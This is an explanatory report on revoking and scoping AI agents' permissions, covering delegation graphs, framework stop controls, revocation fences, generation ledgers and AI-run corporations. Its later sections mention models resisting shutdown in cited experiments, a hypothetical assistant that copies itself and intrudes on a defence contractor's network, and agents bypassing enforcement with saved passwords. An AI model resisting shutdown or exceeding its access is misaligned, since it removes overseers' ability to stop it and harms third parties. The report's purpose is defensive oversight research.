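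Shorter tokens also require a more reliable authorisation server, because agents cannot renew their tokens while it is down. In a ten-minute outage, about a sixth of agents with 60-minute tokens lose access, while all agents with five-minute tokens lose it within the first five minutes.

Heartbeats are just as strict, because a service cannot tell a parent that has stopped from one whose messages are getting lost. A healthy group of agents would freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, which Deochake acknowledges would be unacceptable for some critical work. Occasional losses matter much less. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Giving helpers heartbeats for three periods in advance lowered that to 0.01%, but let them keep working for up to 30 seconds longer after a shutdown.

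An attacker who blocks the connection between Birch's service and the issuer can keep using a revoked token if the service fails open, or stop Birch's business if it fails closed. Deochake argues for refusing by default because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm.

That argument is strong for payments but weaker for reading stock levels. *Provable Authority* sets a separate maximum age for each piece of evidence, depending on its source and the risk of the transaction. Birch could let agents read stock levels using a check up to an hour old but refuse new reservations when the last check is more than a minute old. During the ten-minute failure, Ash's agent could still see what was in stock but would have to wait to reserve any of it.

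### When another grant supports the same agent

Birch may also cut off too much. Suppose Birch has authorised both Ash's agent and Cedar's, and each has given the same packing helper permission to reserve tape. The helper has started a program that checks labels. Ash's agent now withdraws the permission it gave the helper.

Many systems treat delegations as a family tree in which everyone has one parent. They would remove the helper and everything below it, including the label checker, and Cedar's orders would stop even though Cedar's agent had withdrawn nothing. VERA avoids this by asking who would still have authority if that one delegation had never existed:

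T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the full set of valid delegations, and e is the one being withdrawn. The function "reach" returns every agent that can trace its authority back to an original grantor, and the backslash means "except for". T is therefore the set of agents that lose all authority when e is withdrawn. Here T is empty, because the helper and the label checker both trace their authority through Cedar's agent.

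Liu and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, in which a revocation misses an agent that should lose access. If the label checker ran at another company and the helper's only authority came from Ash's agent, both should lose access, but a revocation inside Ash's systems would remove only the helper. OAuth token revocation has this limitation because it happens at the server that issued the token. Kubernetes and SPIFFE, two widely used systems for managing server software, also stop at the boundary of one organisation or domain.

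Withdrawing several delegations at once can cause another error. If Ash's and Cedar's agents both withdraw their delegations to the helper, it should lose its access. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately finds each time that the other delegation still supports the helper, so it revokes nothing. In almost 40,000 simulated batches, checking separately failed to revoke at least one agent's access about 21% of the time. Removing the whole batch from G before working out which agents keep access prevents this error.

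VERA also lets a service check the result without contacting a central server. The grantor's company signs each delegation, and the recipient's company signs a list of every delegation the recipient has accepted. Without that list, someone could hide Cedar's delegation and make the helper appear to have lost all its support. For a network of 2,000 agents, finding T took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signatures took about half a second. The service does this once per revocation, not on every request.

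Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a tool for building groups of agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one grantor. They examined 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent had another valid grant. VERA kept the agent's access in every case, while the family-tree method always removed it.

The researchers chose those 320 cases because another grant existed, and VERA counts keeping the agent as the right answer. The result therefore shows that the software follows its rule, but gives little evidence of how often companies face the problem. The researchers also extracted 47 diagrams from 28 public LangGraph applications, and in 31 of the diagrams, at least one component had several parents. This is better evidence of how common the problem is, but the diagrams only show which parts of a program can call which others, not what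 permissions anyone gave them in practice.

VERA's rule also assumes that any one valid grant is enough. If Birch and Ash have agreed that both must approve, the agent should lose access as soon as either withdraws. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) handles this by recording the smallest sets of approvals that are sufficient. Under a two-of-three rule, those sets are Birch and Ash, Birch and Cedar, and Ash and Cedar. If Birch withdraws, only the last set remains, so the agent keeps its access only if Ash and Cedar have both approved.

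Zhu and Wang also deal with work that is already under way. Suppose the packing helper is reserving 20 units for Ash's agent when the delegation ends, and Cedar's agent has allowed it only 10. If the helper carried on, it would still be using Ash's permission while appearing to use Cedar's. Zhu and Wang would let the job continue only if the system explicitly moved it to Cedar's grant and that grant was enough by itself. Cedar's grant covers only 10 units, so the reservation has to stop, but the helper can still order up to 10 units for Cedar.

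VERA's revocation is weak and global under the 2001 classification. This suits the end of a business relationship, but it is wrong for a stolen key, because the thief could continue under Cedar's grant. Liu and colleagues accept that a stolen key calls for revoking every permission the agent holds. Birch's revocation form should therefore include a field for the reason, because "Ash no longer needs this helper" and "someone has copied this helper's key" require different actions on the same record.

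## When is a revocation complete?

Suppose Ash's purchasing agent starts placing faulty orders on a Friday. At 5 p.m. Birch revokes the agent's permission and Ash shuts the agent down. Birch's authorisation server confirms the revocation, and the agent disappears from Ash's list of running programs. At 9 p.m. a delivery of packing tape arrives, and Birch's database reserves 40 units of it for Ash.

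At 3 p.m. the agent had asked Birch's service to reserve the tape as soon as it came in. The permission was still valid, so the service accepted the job and queued it. A background program runs queued jobs with its own database login and doesn't check the agent's permission, so revoking the permission didn't stop the job.

Zhu and Wang use a similar case to show why three common signs of success prove little:

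| Sign | What it shows | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms a cancellation. | The service accepted or attempted the cancellation. | Work under way, helpers it started and messages it sent |
| The agent's process ends. | One program has stopped. | Queued jobs, timers, remote tasks and copies of the agent |
| The server revokes the token. | The server no longer accepts that token. | Other tokens derived from it, stored results of earlier checks and jobs already accepted |

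Cancelling an agent's task may not stop the work. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols. Under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. Neither could guarantee much more, because a remote service may already have sent a payment when the cancellation arrives. None of the seven has a control that finds other agents already acting on the stopped agent's output.

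### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software kit that runs the model's steps and provides controls for pausing or cancelling them. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six: LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI, and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. The basic tests used no AI model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each test program had a tool that wrote one line to a log, a stand-in for a payment or an email. Khan checked whether the line appeared after the program had reported a stop.

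Cancellation failed in all six frameworks for at least one kind of tool. In the five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread finished its work after the cancellation had reached the caller. Khan also tested asynchronous tools, which Python can interrupt while they wait, in three of those frameworks, and those tools stopped. The JavaScript version of LangGraph could not stop even asynchronous tools. Someone who presses "cancel" therefore can't tell whether a tool will stop without knowing how it was written.

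Time limits gave more varied results. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, the action could happen after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's kit did not allow a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt, so developers at least learn of the problem before they rely on the limit.

Pauses for approval also failed to stop some actions. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the pause held back only the part of the workflow that asked. For example, if an agent asks a manager to approve an order and emails the supplier in the same step, the email goes out while the manager is still deciding, and a refusal comes too late to stop it. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the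 pause went ahead, and none of the 694 scheduled after it did.

Khan then let four AI models choose the steps. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. The models differed only in how often they requested the action alongside other calls. Whenever a model did this, LangGraph carried out the action before the decision. Khan had picked three tasks that were likely to trigger the fault. On customer-service tasks from an outside benchmark, the models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

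Khan found 13 public bug reports about related failures. Six concern repeated actions and two concern cancellation. The other five concern frameworks that mishandle simultaneous approval requests, but none describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding.

Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds actions during an approval pause and blocks any that come from a cancelled run. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked, and each write took about a millisecond longer. The gate cannot stop actions from a tool that bypasses it.

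Programs can also check for cancellation themselves. *Nexus* (2026) describes a test job with twelve stages, each of which writes a record. The researchers cancelled the job after the third stage. A version that checked for cancellation before every write stopped without making the other nine writes. This method can't interrupt a job that never reaches its next check.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs a model as an agent, lists what a stop has to cover: running tools, helpers, open approval requests and further calls to the model. It also describes less obvious failures. In one, a stop closes an open approval request and the software sends the model the message "denied, do not retry", although nobody denied the request. In another, someone kills a program just after it locks a resource, which leaves both the lock and the program's last command in place.

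### The six stages of a revocation

Birch's queued job was already past the gateway. When several gateways enforce a permission, news of the revocation also has to reach each of them. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation. |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed message about it. |
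| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message. |
| C3 | The receiver has checked the message and stored it. |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the permission and has returned a receipt. |
| C5 | No action under the permission has taken effect through any gateway during a set period afterwards. |

For a permission e and an observation period W, the revocation is complete when

C0(e) ∧ C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W) holds for every gateway g,

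where ∧ means "and". The formula leaves out C1 to C3 because they show only that the message is making progress.

Liu and colleagues prove that nobody who sees only C0 to C3 can tell whether a revocation is complete. Suppose that on two evenings at Birch, the server records a revocation and sends the message, and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. On Monday, every gateway then blocks the agent. On Tuesday, the link to one gateway fails, and the agent reserves stock through that gateway. The records up to C3 are identical, so any rule based on them must give the same answer for both evenings, even though the revocation is complete only on Monday.

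The proof allows for an exception when gateways behave predictably without receiving updates. If every gateway refuses requests once its information is too old, Birch can work out from the clock when the last one must have stopped honoring the revoked permission. Deochake's heartbeat credentials work this way.

The researchers created the Tuesday case in their experiment with eight gateways, which ran on 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source login system, sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. A firewall rule blocked the second receiver's messages to its gateways but no other traffic. A test program then made 225 calls, each to create a file or a database row. The researchers measured the effects by checking the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

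The researchers ran 30 blocks, each with a normal delivery, a delivery with the fault and a recovery after they removed the fault. In every block, 112 calls (49.78%) got through under the fault, and all of them took effect. No calls took effect after normal delivery or recovery. They repeated all 30 blocks on a second set of 16 servers and got the same counts.

The 49.78% reflects how the researchers set up the experiment, not how often revocations fail. They assigned the calls to the gateways in rotation, so they knew in advance that 112 would go to the four gateways behind the blocked link. With only two gateways behind it, the share would have been about a quarter. The experiment shows that a revocation can reach C3 while the access still works. It also identifies the fault as the cause, because the effects stopped when the researchers removed it.

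In another experiment, a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, chose each step after seeing the result of the last. The researchers revoked its permission just after its first call. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 over another 20 runs. The gateways allowed all of these calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases. The difference is partly because an agent often gives up after a refusal but keeps working when its calls succeed. The agent passed the benchmark's own test of success in only 4 of 60 runs, so the experiment is evidence about access and not about useful work.

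Receipts from the gateways (C4) are better evidence than a stored message, but neither is enough to show that a revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues tried three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave seven false positives, and treating C4 as completion gave five. The full rule gave none, though the researchers had written the test cases themselves. Their monitoring software keeps any violation on record, even if a missing receipt arrives later.

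C5 covers only the gateways, calls and period that the operator has listed. If Birch watches from 5 to 6 p.m., it will see no new reservations and declare the revocation complete, three hours before the queued job runs.

### Requests that have already passed the check

A request can pass the permission check just before a revocation and take effect just after it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, demonstrated this with Kafka, a system that companies use to pass records between programs. Santos-Grueiro paused a write request after Kafka had authorised it, deleted the permission and waited until every server had applied the deletion. When the request resumed, Kafka still saved the record. Santos-Grueiro's first mathematical model described the servers correctly, but it treated the revocation as finished once every server had applied it and did not include the write that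 followed.

An empty queue can be just as misleading. NATS, another messaging system, can show no waiting messages while a program is still working on one it has already taken. Birch's manager may find the queue empty at 9 p.m. because the background program has just picked up the tape order.

Santos-Grueiro separates three conditions that people often treat as one. A permission is closed to future use when nobody can get a new authorisation from it. It is closed to effects when no request it authorised earlier can still do something the owner would reject. The work is idle when nothing authorised earlier can still have any effect. Birch needs only the first two conditions, because it may be willing to let a correct order finish.

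For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a fence that blocks new uses of a revoked permission, then waits for earlier requests to finish before it reports success. In a test deployment, this closed the gap for one common kind of write without delaying unrelated requests. The study covers four systems that Santos-Grueiro chose for their variety, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Birch could instead check the permission again at the moment of the reservation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the service make this check and the change in one indivisible step, so that a revocation can't occur between them. If different systems manage the permission and the data, the permission system can issue a short-lived, single-use authorisation, which the data system can use up as it makes the change.

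In one test, coding agents lost permission to publish to a live system shortly before they tried to do so. A service that checked only whether the target had changed accepted all twelve writes, while one that also rechecked the permission accepted none. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agents published instead to a test system, for which they had separate permission and which their instructions named as the fallback.

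Telling the agent about a revocation is less reliable than checking at the service. In another set of tasks, all five models that Santos-Grueiro tested usually went ahead with the action when they received no notice, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but was less effective with Qwen and Gemma.

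The recheck should require a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose Birch approves an order at the old price, approves it again at the new price, then withdraws the second approval. If the service checks separately that a valid approval exists and that the price is current, both checks would pass, even though the only remaining approval is for the old price.

A permission can also outlast the step of a task that needed it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a monitor that gives a coding agent access to an extra file for part of its work and withdraws it when, for example, the tests pass. A comparison monitor gave the same access at the same time but never withdrew it. The monitor that withdrew access refused all ten later attempts to use it, while the comparison monitor allowed all ten. In six further cases where the agent tried to write through an old permission,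 the first monitor blocked every write and the comparison monitor blocked none. These results show that the mechanism works, but not how often agents try to reuse old access.

In one set of tests on real code projects, agents finished 31 of 42 tasks with early withdrawal of access and all 42 without it. Some permissions ended too soon, and some agents did not ask for new ones. The monitor handled requests one at a time. In a system that runs several at once, it would have to check permission again just before each effect, or a call already under way could take effect after its permission was withdrawn.

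### Closing every path from one grant

The queue, the database and the agent's helpers may belong to different systems, so blocking a revoked grant in one of them is not enough. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang propose a way to follow a single grant across all of them. Their goal is "root-scoped quiescence", which means that nothing relying on the original grant (the "root") can cause a new effect. Work under other grants can continue.

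For Ash's agent, the method would work like this:

1. **Retire the grant.** Each grant has a version number. Birch's central record retires version 1 in one permanent step, after which nobody can issue or delegate authority under it. The same step fixes a list of the messages already sent under version 1 whose outcome is still open.
2. **Fence each enforcement point.** The reservation service, the queue and any outside gateway each add a barrier to their own log. They refuse any version 1 request that comes after the barrier. An action accepted before it counts as a past effect and needs a receipt.
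3. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message on the list must end in exactly one way: the recipient accepts it, a fence refuses it or it expires.
4. **Move shared work.** The system switches a job to another grant if that grant is enough by itself.
5. **Give an answer.** The result is yes, no or indeterminate.

The third step is necessary because every system can look empty while work is still in transit. Suppose the queue reports that it has nothing to send, then sends a job a moment later. Just before the job arrives, the database reports that it has received nothing. Both reports are true, but they miss the job. Comparing totals doesn't solve this, because one lost message and one duplicate can cancel out. The method therefore matches each message by its identifier.

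The fourth step depends on a detailed history of who granted what. As *ResidualAuth* (2026) points out, an agent can have the same access whether one grant or two independent grants support it, so a list of current access doesn't show whether a scheduled job should continue after someone revokes a grant.

In the last step, any known problem gives the answer "no", even if other information is missing. Missing information by itself gives "indeterminate", and waiting alone doesn't change that to "yes". Suppose Birch forwards some orders to a supplier whose system has no way to check or block them. Birch can't tell a finished order from one that is still pending, so the answer remains "indeterminate". Companies that rely on many outside services might rarely get a "yes".

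Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases without using any outside services. Five of the cases show what stops a job that a separate program has already scheduled. In two of them, the controller only sent a cancellation, and the job took effect even though the program had acknowledged the cancellation. In a third, the controller also retired the grant but set up no fence, and the job still took effect. In the last two, the controller retired the grant and set up a fence, which rejected the job.

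The fence also held after a restart and against a program using an out-of-date copy of the records. Other cases covered missing information, messages in transit and jobs with a second grant. All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker confirmed each result and rejected 44 records the researchers had deliberately altered.

These tests show that the software follows the design and that the fence is what stops the late job. For Birch, a fence has an advantage over watching for effects, as in C5, because it will still be in place when the tape arrives at 9 p.m. But the guarantee assumes that every effect passes through a known enforcement point that can refuse it. If the agent once gave a helper a database password, the helper could reserve stock without going through any fence, and Birch might still get a "yes". The method can't find the password, but an audit that compares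 recorded permissions with those that actually work could.

### Stopping new effects and undoing old ones

Completing a revocation doesn't reverse anything the agent did before its access was blocked. Zhu and Wang treat corrections as separate work that needs its own authorisation. Santos-Grueiro adds that a later correction does not erase the original violation, so a system has to stop a forbidden effect before it happens.

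How much Birch can repair depends on the effect. It can cancel a reservation, but a customer it turned away in the meantime may have bought the tape elsewhere. It can ask a supplier to return a payment, but it can't take back an email that someone has read. The agent no longer has permission to make these repairs, so a manager or another program has to make them.

Birch should also put up the fences before it starts repairs. Suppose the agent has already reserved its full 100 units and the database enforces that limit. The queued order for 40 more can't succeed. But if a manager cancels the 100 units while the queue is still open, the order fits within the limit and goes through.

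Sometimes Birch won't know whether there is anything to undo. If the connection fails during a reservation, the agent may receive no reply even though the database has set the stock aside. Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can then repeat the action. Revocation prevents the retry, but someone still has to check the database to find out whether the first attempt worked. They can't rely on the agent's plan, which may list fewer reservations than the database holds. Khan found that after a person approves a paused step, both versions of LangGraph restart it from the beginning and repeat any action it took before the pause, so one order in the plan could leave two reservations to cancel.

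## Who holds the permission when the agent is copied or replaced?

Whether Birch's permission survives a change to Ash or its agent, and who holds it afterwards, depends on what Birch recorded as the grantee. Ash might start a second copy of the agent before the holidays, switch to a newer model in January, and go back to the old one when the new one makes an ordering mistake. Ash might also go out of business while the agent is still running.

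### Seven possible grantees

Birch's record names the agent's public key. It could instead have named the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers, or a software build, which is one exact version of the agent's code and settings, identified by its hash. It could also have named a single running instance, a role such as "Ash's purchasing agent", or Ash itself as the principal. Ash could also have set up a separate company to hold the permission.

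| Grantee | Ash copies the agent | Ash updates the model | Ash rolls the agent back | Ash disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every copy qualifies, and so does any other firm's agent that uses the same model. | The new model has no permission. | The old model qualifies again. | The weights still qualify, but nobody answers for them. |
| Software build | Every copy qualifies. | The new version has no permission. | The old version qualifies again, even if Ash had retired it for a fault. | The build still qualifies, but nobody answers for it. |
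| Running instance | The copy has no permission. | The permission ends if the update needs a restart. | The restored agent is a new instance and has no permission. | The instance keeps its permission until it stops. |
| Key | The copy qualifies if it can use the key. | The new version qualifies if it can use the key. | The old version qualifies if it can use the key. | Whoever controls the key can use the permission. |
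| Role | Every copy that Ash assigns to the role qualifies. | The new version qualifies once Ash assigns it. | The old version qualifies once Ash assigns it. | Nobody can say which program fills the role. |
| Principal (Ash) | All copies act for Ash under one permission. | Nothing changes. | Nothing changes. | The permission has no holder, but its credentials may still work. |
| Separate company | All copies act for the company under one permission. | Nothing changes. | Nothing changes. | The company lasts until someone closes it or the law dissolves it. |

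Weights and builds are poor holders of a permission because any number of programs can match them. Zhu and Wang point out that someone can install the same build twice, run it under two different grants, or restore it after a revocation. A harmless rebuild can also change the hash and end the permission. In their tests, a rule that accepted only an exact match blocked all 18 changes it should have blocked, but also all 14 legitimate ones.

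A permission granted to a running instance covers only that instance and ends when it does. If Ash's agent starts afresh every night, Birch would have to approve a new grantee each time. A permission granted to a role or principal lasts longer but can cover several instances. If one of three copies of Ash's agent starts placing faulty orders, revoking the permission held by "Ash" would stop all three.

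Birch can get most of the benefits of both by recording that the permission and its 100-unit limit belong to Ash, and that each copy has its own key, which Birch can revoke separately. Units used with any of the keys must count toward the same limit.

### What a key can prove

A key-bound credential gives little protection against copying if the private key is in an ordinary file, because a copy of the whole agent includes the key. Restoring a backup can also bring back a key that Ash had deleted.

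Secure hardware prevents this kind of copying. A chip in Ash's server creates the private key, signs requests with it and never releases it, so a thief who copies the server's disk can't use the credential on another machine. If Ash wants to run a second copy elsewhere, that copy needs its own key, so Birch can approve or refuse it.

But the chip can't show which program originated a request. Suppose Ash starts a second copy without telling Birch. The copy sends its requests to the original agent, which has the chip sign them. Birch receives valid signatures and can't tell the two programs apart. An attacker who takes over the running agent can use the chip in the same way until someone cuts off access.

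The chip may not detect a change of model either. If Ash installs a new model on the same server, the new model can use the old one's key. Zhu and Wang describe an earlier design, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, that ties an agent's certificate to its model, tools and permissions. A change to any of these invalidates the certificate. Ash would then have to seek approval for the new model, but this would not settle how much of the old model's allowance the new one should get.

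A hidden copy that works through the original agent can't exceed the original's limit, as long as Birch counts every reservation made with the original's key. The combined limit grows when each copy gets its own allowance.

### Dividing a permission among successors

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) proposes a protocol for passing authority from one version of an agent, called a generation, to the next. The protocol was designed for agents that rewrite their own code, but it would work equally well when a company makes the changes. A ledger outside the agents' control records every generation and its allowance, and the enforcement point checks the ledger before allowing an action.

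Each generation gets a new identity, even if its software is identical to an earlier one's. The identity is a hash of four kinds of information:

- a description of the software
- the original grant
- the generation's parent and all its earlier ancestors
- a serial number that the ledger never reuses

Suppose Ash wants to replace its agent with a new version. The steps would be:

1. Ash registers the new version as a candidate. Ash can test it, but it can't yet reserve anything at Birch.
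2. An independent party approves the candidate. Neither the candidate nor whoever proposed it can give this approval, even through a second account.
3. The ledger sets aside the allowance that the new version will receive. Until the handover is complete, the old version can't make new reservations.
4. In one indivisible step, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one.

If the ledger retired and activated versions in two separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions active, or neither.

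Copying, which the protocol calls a fork, works in a similar way. The ledger retires the parent and activates two or more children in the same step, so if Ash wants to keep the original running, the original has to become one of the children. The children divide whatever the parent had left.

The budget rule is that units already spent plus units still allocated may not exceed the grant:

c + Σ b ≤ B

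Here c is the total that all generations, including retired ones, have spent under the grant. Σ b is the total that the active generations still have available, and B is the size of the grant.

Suppose Birch grants Ash's agent 100 units in total, and the agent has used 30 when Ash makes a copy. If both programs simply keep the remaining allowance, each can use 70 more:

30 + 70 + 70 = 170

Under the protocol, Ash has to divide the 70 units. It might give 40 to one child and 30 to the other:

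30 + 40 + 30 = 100

The rule also applies to later generations. If the first child uses 10 of its 40 units and Ash then replaces it, the successor can receive at most 30. In total, 40 units have then been spent and 60 are still allocated.

If the successor makes mistakes, Ash might restore the code that the agent ran on its first day, when all 100 units were available. The ledger records the restored software as a new generation descended from the faulty one. It needs fresh approval and can receive no more units than the faulty version had left, so a rollback does not restore spent units.

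Retiring a generation does not affect its descendants, but Birch can instead cut a generation, which ends the authority of everything descended from it. If Birch discovers that an attacker tampered with the agent before the fork, Birch can cut the compromised generation, and the enforcement point will refuse the next request from either child or any of their successors. Birch doesn't have to find them first. Even a copy that has been offline for a month still lists the cut ancestor in its identity, so its first new request fails.

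A descendant can continue only under a new grant that does not depend on the old one. The ledger accepts such a grant only when no other generation in the group is active. So if Birch cuts one branch and wants to give a clean program from it a new grant, it must stop the healthy branches too. This keeps the accounts simple, but it could be inconvenient for a company running many agents.

A fork can also separate permissions that are dangerous together. Suppose one child can read supplier prices and the other can email outsiders. Neither could leak the prices alone, but together they could. Zhu and Wang would treat "send supplier prices to an outside address" as a single action that one grant must fully authorise. The enforcement point must then recognise when an email contains those prices, which is hard if the agents have reworded them.

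Birch would need to adapt the protocol to its own permission. The protocol's budget covers total use and never restores spent units, whereas Birch lets the agent have 100 units on reserve at any one time, so Birch would need a rule for returning units after an order ships. The prototype also never lets two active generations hold the same kind of right, so Ash's two children could not both have a general right to reserve stock. Birch would have to define narrower rights, such as one for reserving tape and another for reserving boxes.

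### How well the protocol has been tested

Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 decisions. Twenty-four involved changes to parts of an agent, such as its code, model or memory rules, and eight involved events such as forks, rollbacks and revoked ancestors. The prototype decided all 32 correctly, allowing 14 and refusing 18, whether the commands arrived as direct calls or through a message system.

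Both routes use the same ledger, so their agreement shows only that the answer doesn't depend on how a command arrives. The comparison with simpler rules is more informative. A rule that checked each new version separately got 29 of the 32 cases right, but it let sibling copies duplicate a budget. A rule that revoked permissions along chains of delegation got 23 right. The researchers wrote both the cases and the simplified versions of the competing rules, so these scores don't predict how existing products would perform.

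The researchers also stopped the program at 16 points during a replacement. After each restart, exactly one version, either the old or the new, was in charge. A separately written checker accepted all 64 original records and rejected 28 that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

Zhu and Wang tried the protocol on two public systems for agents that change themselves. One of these, OurArk, creates descendants of an agent. They made a descendant in which 162 of 176 inherited files had changed, restarted it and transferred authority to it. The enforcement point allowed the descendant's action and refused the same action from its parent.

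The other was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The researchers used its editing tool to make one change they had written themselves, rather than running its full self-improvement process, and the handover worked the same way. They replayed the 32 decisions with both systems, but each system provided only one real handover.

Like the revocation fences, the protocol depends on complete mediation, meaning every action that matters passes through an enforcement point. A retired version of the agent with a saved database password could bypass that point.

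The prototype also does not authenticate callers. It checks that records are consistent with each other, but not that the sender of a request has the right key, so a copy could claim its parent's identity and spend its parent's allowance. In a real system, each generation could have its own key in secure hardware. A generation could still sign requests for an unregistered copy, but the two would share one allowance, so the budget rule would hold.

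Another gap is that none of the eight fields the prototype uses to describe an agent is specifically for its prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. If Ash keeps the prompt outside the agent's code, it might change the instructions completely without creating a new generation. A company using the protocol would have to add fields for anything else that affects what its agents do.

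### Thin and thick identity

Suppose one generation of Ash's agent ties up stock that other customers needed. The ledger shows which generation did it, but not who should pay or whether a penalty would make the next generation behave better.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals.

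They imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Thin identity would let investigators trace that agent to the person who set it to work, and thick identity would let them determine which of the programs formed a single agent.

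Thin identity, which links each agent to an identifiable person, is the more familiar problem. Banks already have to identify their customers, and a similar rule could require a known person behind every agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that this is necessary but not enough, because the responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. They add that even a careful owner can't predict or supervise every decision, and that trying to would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. They compare this with employment, where the law can hold a worker liable as well as the employer.

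They therefore want the law to be able to act on agents directly, for example by taking money that an agent needs for its goals. Their argument assumes only that agents change their plans when the consequences change, not that they are conscious or fear punishment.

The penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine indistinguishable twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins share goals and don't mind which of them achieves them, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on. A court has to know whether the twins share goals before it can choose an effective penalty.

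Copies of an AI raise the same difficulty. If Ash tells one copy of its agent to minimise costs and another never to run out of stock, the two may work against each other despite using the same model. Agents from different companies may cooperate so closely that they behave as one. An agent can also change gradually as Ash replaces its model, prompt and memory, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent.

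There is little direct evidence about whether AI models treat their copies as part of themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models sometimes resisted being shut down, and did so more often when the prompt told them that the machine hosted their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the prompt combined a fact about copies with a dramatic warning, and the models may have been responding to the warning.

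Birch can manage its permission without thick identity. It needs to know whom to bill, which key to block and how many units remain, and none of these depends on whether two copies of the agent have the same goals. Thick identity matters if a court wants to deter the agent itself.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both identity problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A managing AI would hold the company's master key and issue narrower tokens to other agents, such as one that lets an agent spend up to $100. A public registry would connect the company's keys to its owners.

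The law would treat anything an agent did with the company's credentials as the company's own act. If the agent's token covered the action, the company could not escape a contract by arguing that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

If Birch granted the permission to an A-corp, the company's managers could copy, update or roll back its agents without changing the grantee named in Birch's record. Birch would check each agent's token and bill the company, and could sue it over an unpaid order. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable in some cases, for example if they had left the company with too little money or used it to hide fraud.

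The company's agents would still have to share one count of reserved units. The master key would also be a serious weakness, because a thief who copied it could act as the company.

So far, the A-corp provides thin identity and a lasting name. The argument that it would also produce thick identity has five steps:

1. An agent needs resources to achieve its goals, above all the computing power that it runs on.
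2. The A-corp owns those resources, and a court can take them if the company causes harm.
3. The managing AI therefore has a reason to avoid harm and to share control only with agents whose goals match its own.
4. Some managers will choose badly. Agents with conflicting goals will then use up the company's money, and the company will fail.
5. The companies that survive will behave like single agents with consistent goals, and they will respond to legal penalties.

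Arbel and colleagues see a great advantage in this arrangement because nobody outside the company has to work out what its agents want or how many there are. The third step relies on incentives and the fourth on selection, and both steps are open to objection.

### Would incentives and selection work?

A managing AI can choose partners that share its goals only if it can tell what those goals are. Arbel and colleagues accept that AIs may not know their own goals, let alone those of others. Even an AI that understood itself well could draw conclusions only about exact copies. In their example, two copies of a model might cooperate or compete when one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Identical copies could also compete if each had the goal of completing the task itself.

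They expect managers to deal with this uncertainty as human employers do, by starting new agents with narrow permissions and granting more over time. This should catch many incompetent or openly uncooperative agents, but it would work less well against an agent that behaved perfectly until it received full access.

The human owner also weakens the incentive. An owner could close the company or take its money as dividends, so the managing AI can't count on using the company's assets later. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner has no natural reason to let an AI spend the company's money on the AI's own goals, but they suggest that owners might let a successful AI use some of it as a kind of salary.

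A court can also take only what the company has, so a company with $10,000 loses the same amount whether it causes $10,000 of damage or $10 million. An agent created for one short job may have little reason to care whether the company still has money next year. Minimum funding or compulsory insurance might help with large harms, but neither would give a temporary agent a reason to care about the long term.

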